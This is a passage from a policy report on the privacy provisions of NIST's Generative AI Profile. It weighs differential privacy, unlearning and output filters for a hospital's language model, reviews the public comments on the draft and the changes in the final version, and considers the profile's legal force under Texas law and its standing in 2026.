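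Near and Darais left the choice of parameters to a future standard. The final version, which NIST released in March 2025, still described a lack of standards as an obstacle and gave the example of a vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify the people in a database. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that choosing ε is no longer an obstacle in machine learning because researchers now have enough guidelines. That may be true for specialists, but a hospital comparing two suppliers can't just pick the one with the lower ε. Kulynych points out in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* that a system with ε = 6 can be less private than one with ε = 8 if their δ values differ.

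The hospital also has to decide what counts as one record. If it protects each message separately, a patient who sent forty messages gets much weaker protection than one who sent a single message. It could protect all of a patient's messages together, but then a mother's message about her son's illness counts as hers, not his. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) cites this difficulty with text as one reason differential privacy doesn't fully match what people expect when they contribute data.

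The best test of differential privacy on a whole language model comes from Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), which describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they counted near-copies. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, had memorized a detectable amount.

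This is a strong result, but the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If someone's details appear in two sequences, the limit for that person doubles to ε = 4, and a 1% probability could rise to about 55%. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. The test looked for long passages, so it can't rule out that the model memorized something as short as a phone number.

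The privacy cost a lot of performance. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had VaultGemma and other models write encyclopedia articles, and used software to check what percentage of the claims were accurate. The table combines their results with Google's:

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
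|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy of articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Accuracy of articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy isn't the only reason for the gap. But a Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, though twice its size, also scored about 50% on both sets of articles. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which came out in 2019, before the articles were written.

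The hospital would be fine-tuning an existing model, which is much cheaper than training one privately from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues also tested private fine-tuning, using GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were new to the model, 32.9% of its claims were accurate before fine-tuning. Afterward, the figure was 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. So at ε = 8, already a weak privacy guarantee, the model seems to have learned almost no new facts about these topics. In a smaller experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them when ε was 13 or less, even after seeing each one 900 times.

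A privately fine-tuned model also often makes something up when it has failed to learn a fact, which could be dangerous in a reply to a patient. However, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant damage to what the model knew before fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning might therefore suit a hospital that only wants the model to pick up its doctors' tone, not learn medical facts from their messages. It wouldn't protect the supplier's original training data, because it doesn't erase anything the model has already memorized.

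### Synthetic data, deduplication, filters and unlearning

If the hospital trains a model on real messages and has it write synthetic ones, the synthetic messages can contain details the model memorized. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this, but the synthetic messages are then likely to have the errors found by Ramesh and colleagues, who chose their setup to resemble the way researchers generate private synthetic text. Synthetic messages would be fine for testing whether the software works, but they are riskier for training a tool that gives medical information.

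Deduplication takes little compute and is worth doing on large web collections, where the same text can appear many times. It is less promising for fine-tuning. A patient's unusual story may appear only once in a hospital's archive, and a model fine-tuned on it can still memorize the story. The hospital should still remove duplicates, but this won't protect that patient. Other changes to training may also help. The VaultGemma paper reports that memorization fell from one ordinary Gemma model to the next, and attributes this to changes in design and training.

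Output filters are also worth having because they can catch a memorized phone number before anyone sees it, but the book extraction experiments showed that they are not reliable. A filter that blocks exact copies can also miss a paraphrase, and a paraphrased diagnosis is just as private as the original. Images and voices are harder to filter because a face, for example, has no standard format to search for.

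Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It would be the obvious way to meet a patient's request to delete her messages, but it is difficult to verify. Membership inference is too unreliable on single documents for a failed attack to show that her messages are gone. Retraining the model without them is more reliable but much more expensive. Regulators can demand something close to retraining. Kota describes a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused the photo company Everalbum of keeping the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. The Commission's order required the deletion of users' content and the models and algorithms developed from it.

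The hospital can avoid much of this trouble by keeping patients' facts out of the model. It could fine-tune on a small set of messages from patients who agreed, and have the software look up the relevant medical record each time it drafts a reply. When the hospital deletes something from the record, the next draft can't include it. The main danger is then that the software opens the wrong patient's record. None of these training methods would prevent that, so the hospital would need strict access controls.

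## How was the profile received, and what standing does it have now?

NIST published a draft of the profile on April 29, 2024. In a Federal Register notice, NIST (2024) asked for comments by June 2. NIST (2024) lists 82 responses, including those from Amazon, OpenAI, the health care company Kaiser Permanente, several universities, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 other states. Several commenters praised the draft overall but wanted very different things from it on privacy.

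### What commenters wanted on privacy

BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies, asked NIST to "enable full legal use of data to train AI systems", and specifically included personal data. This request was broader than the word "legal" suggests, because the United States had no general federal privacy law in 2024 and companies could legally train on a lot of personal data without asking the people it described. BSA's wording would have largely settled the question of consent in the developers' favor.

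BSA also wanted NIST to acknowledge that keeping documentation for a long time raises privacy issues. That is a good point, even if companies have other reasons to want fewer records. If a hospital's test log shows that a model leaked a patient's diagnosis, the log contains the diagnosis too. Deleting the log would make the leak harder to trace, so the hospital would do better to keep it and redact the patient's details.

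EPIC (2024), a privacy nonprofit, recommended that NIST treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of the general AI risks in the AI RMF, because many of the same remedies work for both. One such remedy is data minimization, collecting and keeping only the data that a purpose requires. EPIC had already asked NIST for stronger data minimization standards in response to an earlier request. In September 2024, commenting on a different NIST draft, EPIC pointed out that developers scrape personal data from the web and buy it from data brokers, and that some also train on users' prompts and emails. Data minimization acts before any of this data can leak, while most of the profile's tests come later.

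The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties nonprofit, had made a similar argument in February 2024, before the draft existed. It thought generative AI needed no separate framework and worried that companies would rush to deal with chatbots without building the basic processes that any AI system needs. It cited a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organizations said they had enough in-house expertise to assess AI risks. It accepted that generative AI can call for some extra methods, which is important for privacy. Data minimization helps with any system, but generative models also need some tests of their own because they can output someone's address, unlike a résumé screener that produces only a score.

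Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, made the most detailed privacy requests of these commenters. It asked for an explicit action on data minimization, and for developers to let people opt out of training or, better, to use only the data of people who opt in. Its example of a good opt-out was BigCode, a project that trains models on computer code. BigCode keeps a public registry of requests, lets people check whether their data is included, and promises not to train future models on withdrawn data, though this doesn't remove what existing models have memorized. Requiring opt-in would protect privacy more, but a developer can't ask everyone who is mentioned on the web, so a strict version would rule out most web scraping.

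Hugging Face also advised NIST not to rely on tracing a model's output back to its training data, which it said is still an open research problem unless the model copies text word for word. It wanted NIST to focus on consent and safeguards from the start.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, took a position between BSA's and Hugging Face's. It accepted "legitimate interest" as a basis for scraping public data. Under UK and EU law, this lets an organization use personal data without consent if it has a valid reason that the person's rights don't outweigh. CIPL said the developer should have to demonstrate a specific interest and put safeguards in place. It also said this principle is useful even in countries whose law has no such basis.

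Developers can't predict everything people will do with a general model, so CIPL wanted purpose specification to allow broad and flexible purposes. But someone who posted a résumé in 2012 would learn almost nothing from a purpose broad enough to cover every use of a chatbot. CIPL hoped to make up for this with transparency toward the companies and people who use the model, which leaves out people who never use it but whose data helped train it.

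SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned that the draft's remedies could expose data. It said that outside audits could reveal sensitive data in training sets. It also objected on security grounds to MP-4.1-012, a draft action that recommended sharing data so that others could reproduce a developer's results, though Hugging Face supported it. Both had a point, since outsiders can't properly check a training set without access to it, but every extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

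The other warning concerned content provenance. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written for a consumer advocacy group, Garcia (2024) argued that provenance data can include sensitive information about a system's users. Making the data hard to remove helps against forgery but worsens the privacy problem. For example, someone who uses an AI tool to edit a video of police violence may have good reasons to remove their name and location before posting it. Garcia wanted organizations to consider whether the benefits of tracking justify such risks.

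### What changed between the draft and the final version

When the draft came out, the Department of Commerce (2024) announced 13 risks and more than 400 actions, although the draft listed only 12 risks. In July, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024) gave the totals as 12 risks and "just over 200 actions". The commenters' references to particular actions show where some of the cuts fell:

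| | Draft, April 2024 | Final version, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested actions | More than 400 | 212 |
| Actions marked "foundational" | More than 315 | None |
| Actions under MAP 4.1 | At least 17 | 10 |
| Actions under MEASURE 2.10 (privacy risk) | At least 6 | 3 |
| Data Privacy covers unauthorized use | No | Yes |

"Foundational" meant that organizations should treat an action as part of the minimum. SIIA argued that no single minimum could suit every company and system, and both SIIA and CIPL worried about the burden on small firms. The final version is much less burdensome for those firms. It also connects each risk to the AI RMF's characteristics of trustworthy AI, as SIIA had asked. SIIA had matched "privacy-enhanced" only with Data Privacy, but NIST matched it with six risks. NIST's matching better reflects how often privacy problems appear under other risks.

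A match between a request and the final text doesn't show that the request caused the change. For example, CIPL put Data Privacy among the technical risks but noted that the risk can also come from misuse and harm society as a whole. NIST's optional grouping lists Data Privacy under all three headings, but NIST could have decided on this independently.

EPIC got part of what it wanted. NIST kept a separate list of generative AI risks but told organizations to continue using the AI RMF and its Playbook. It did not add an action on data minimization. The closest action is MP-4.1-005, on policies for collecting and keeping data, and a company could satisfy it with a policy of keeping all the data it collects.

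The final version's advice on consent is weaker than the draft's. Hugging Face had singled out MS-2.10-006 as the draft's action on consent mechanisms, but the final version has no MS-2.10 actions after MS-2.10-003. The nearest remaining action, MS-2.2-003, covers people who take part in evaluations, not people whose data trained the model. Cutting the list of actions in half made it more usable, but the action on consent should have been kept.

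The profile only partly matches what BSA wanted. Action MP-4.1-010 calls for checking whether the use of sensitive training data is legal, which is close to BSA's standard, but the new wording about unauthorized use departs from that standard. NIST also didn't act on BSA's warning about documentation. In action GV-1.5-003, it tells organizations to keep a history of their testing without mentioning that the history may contain personal data.

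BSA, CIPL and SIIA wanted NIST to separate the duties of companies that build models from those of companies that use them. SIIA gave the example of documenting data sources, which a company that only licenses a model can't do. The final version still leaves readers to work out which duties apply to which companies.

Garcia's comments suggest that MS-2.10-002, on what users expect from content provenance, might belong under privacy risk after all, because provenance tracking can itself threaten privacy. NIST could have explained this connection.

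### Commentary and use

Law firms mostly summarized the profile. Hunton's *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks* lists some of the draft's actions, including privacy audits and synthetic data, but doesn't discuss whether they work. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the final version says it has over 400 actions, but only the draft had that many, and the final version has about half as many.

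In the press, Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, called the four drafts NIST released in April 2024 "substantial but incremental". This fairly describes the privacy material, which applies familiar principles to a new technology and leaves the hard questions about consent open.

There is some evidence that people use the profile. The Illinois ARDC, which registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, hosts a guide to AI that cites the profile in a discussion of how AI tools keep data. The guide is more practical about retention than NIST is. It warns lawyers that a tool may store a client's information in several layers, each with its own retention period, and that consumer tools usually give users little or no control over deletion.

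Companies can also use the profile through other standards. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links the profile to a private catalogue of security and privacy controls. A company that already uses the catalogue can look up which of its existing controls correspond to a NIST outcome instead of starting over. But readers can't tell from a published mapping how many companies have used it, or from a citation in a guide whether anyone ran the tests. Neither shows whether the profile has prevented any leaks.

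### How voluntary guidance can gain force

Garcia also argues that voluntary privacy guidance may fail because companies have a stronger financial reason to address copyright. Copyright law imposes known penalties, and rights holders have a financial incentive to sue, so companies can estimate the cost of infringement and will budget for it. The cost of privacy harms is harder to estimate, and much of it falls on people outside the company. Garcia notes that even where privacy law applies, compliance costs vary widely between companies. A company that treats all twelve risks as optional may therefore spend its money on copyright and neglect privacy.

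The usual reply is that voluntary guidance can become binding in other ways. The simplest is a contract. A hospital could license a model only if the supplier agrees to carry out the red-teaming in MS-2.10-001 and share the results. This works only if the hospital has enough bargaining power and writes its own pass mark into the contract, since NIST doesn't provide one.

Texas law also gives the profile legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prohibits certain AI systems, such as those intentionally designed to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it "substantially complies" with the most recent version of the profile, which the act names by title, or with another recognized AI risk framework.

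This gives companies a reason to follow the profile, but its benefit to privacy is limited. The defense applies only to violations of that act, so it wouldn't excuse a hospital that broke HIPAA by leaking a diagnosis. It is also unclear what substantial compliance means for a list of 212 optional actions. A company could follow most of them and skip every privacy test. Because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile, NIST could change the terms of the Texas defense by revising the profile.

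Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as originally passed, offered a similar defense to companies that followed the AI RMF itself. The state legislature postponed the act in 2025, so the Texas law is the better example of the profile gaining legal force.

### The profile's standing in late 2026

The profile was not withdrawn when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. NIST had cited its own governing statute as well as the order in its request for comments, so it can keep the profile in place as a voluntary guide.

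The revision of the AI RMF is more likely to affect the profile. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists this among the agency's tasks. In August, the web version of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* still described the revised version as "in progress".

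The Action Plan's instruction mentions the AI RMF, not the profile, and privacy isn't among the subjects it lists for removal. If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, it would most obviously affect the entries on information integrity, environmental impact and bias. Changing the bias entry would still affect Section 2.4, which relies on it to explain how a model's predictions about people can lead to unfair decisions.

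If NIST renumbers or deletes subcategories of the AI RMF, some of the profile's action labels will refer to the wrong subcategory or to one that no longer exists. NIST has said it will update the Playbook after it revises the framework. Companies that use the profile's labels in contracts or software should record which version they used.

NIST has not abandoned the framework. Its main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026), still links to the AI RMF and to a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. The page's title reflects a change in vocabulary. NIST's November 2026 draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* refers to "SI systems", and NIST intends the draft's terms to inform other standards and future practice guides. A revised profile could therefore use quite different language even if its advice on privacy stayed the same.

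The NIST Privacy Framework, a separate voluntary guide to managing privacy risk in any technology, may offer some new advice. NIST (2025) released a public draft of version 1.1 on April 14, 2025, with new material on the privacy risks of AI. Guidance on data minimization and on people's control over their data would fit well there, because the framework covers how an organization handles personal data from collection to deletion, whether or not an AI model is involved.
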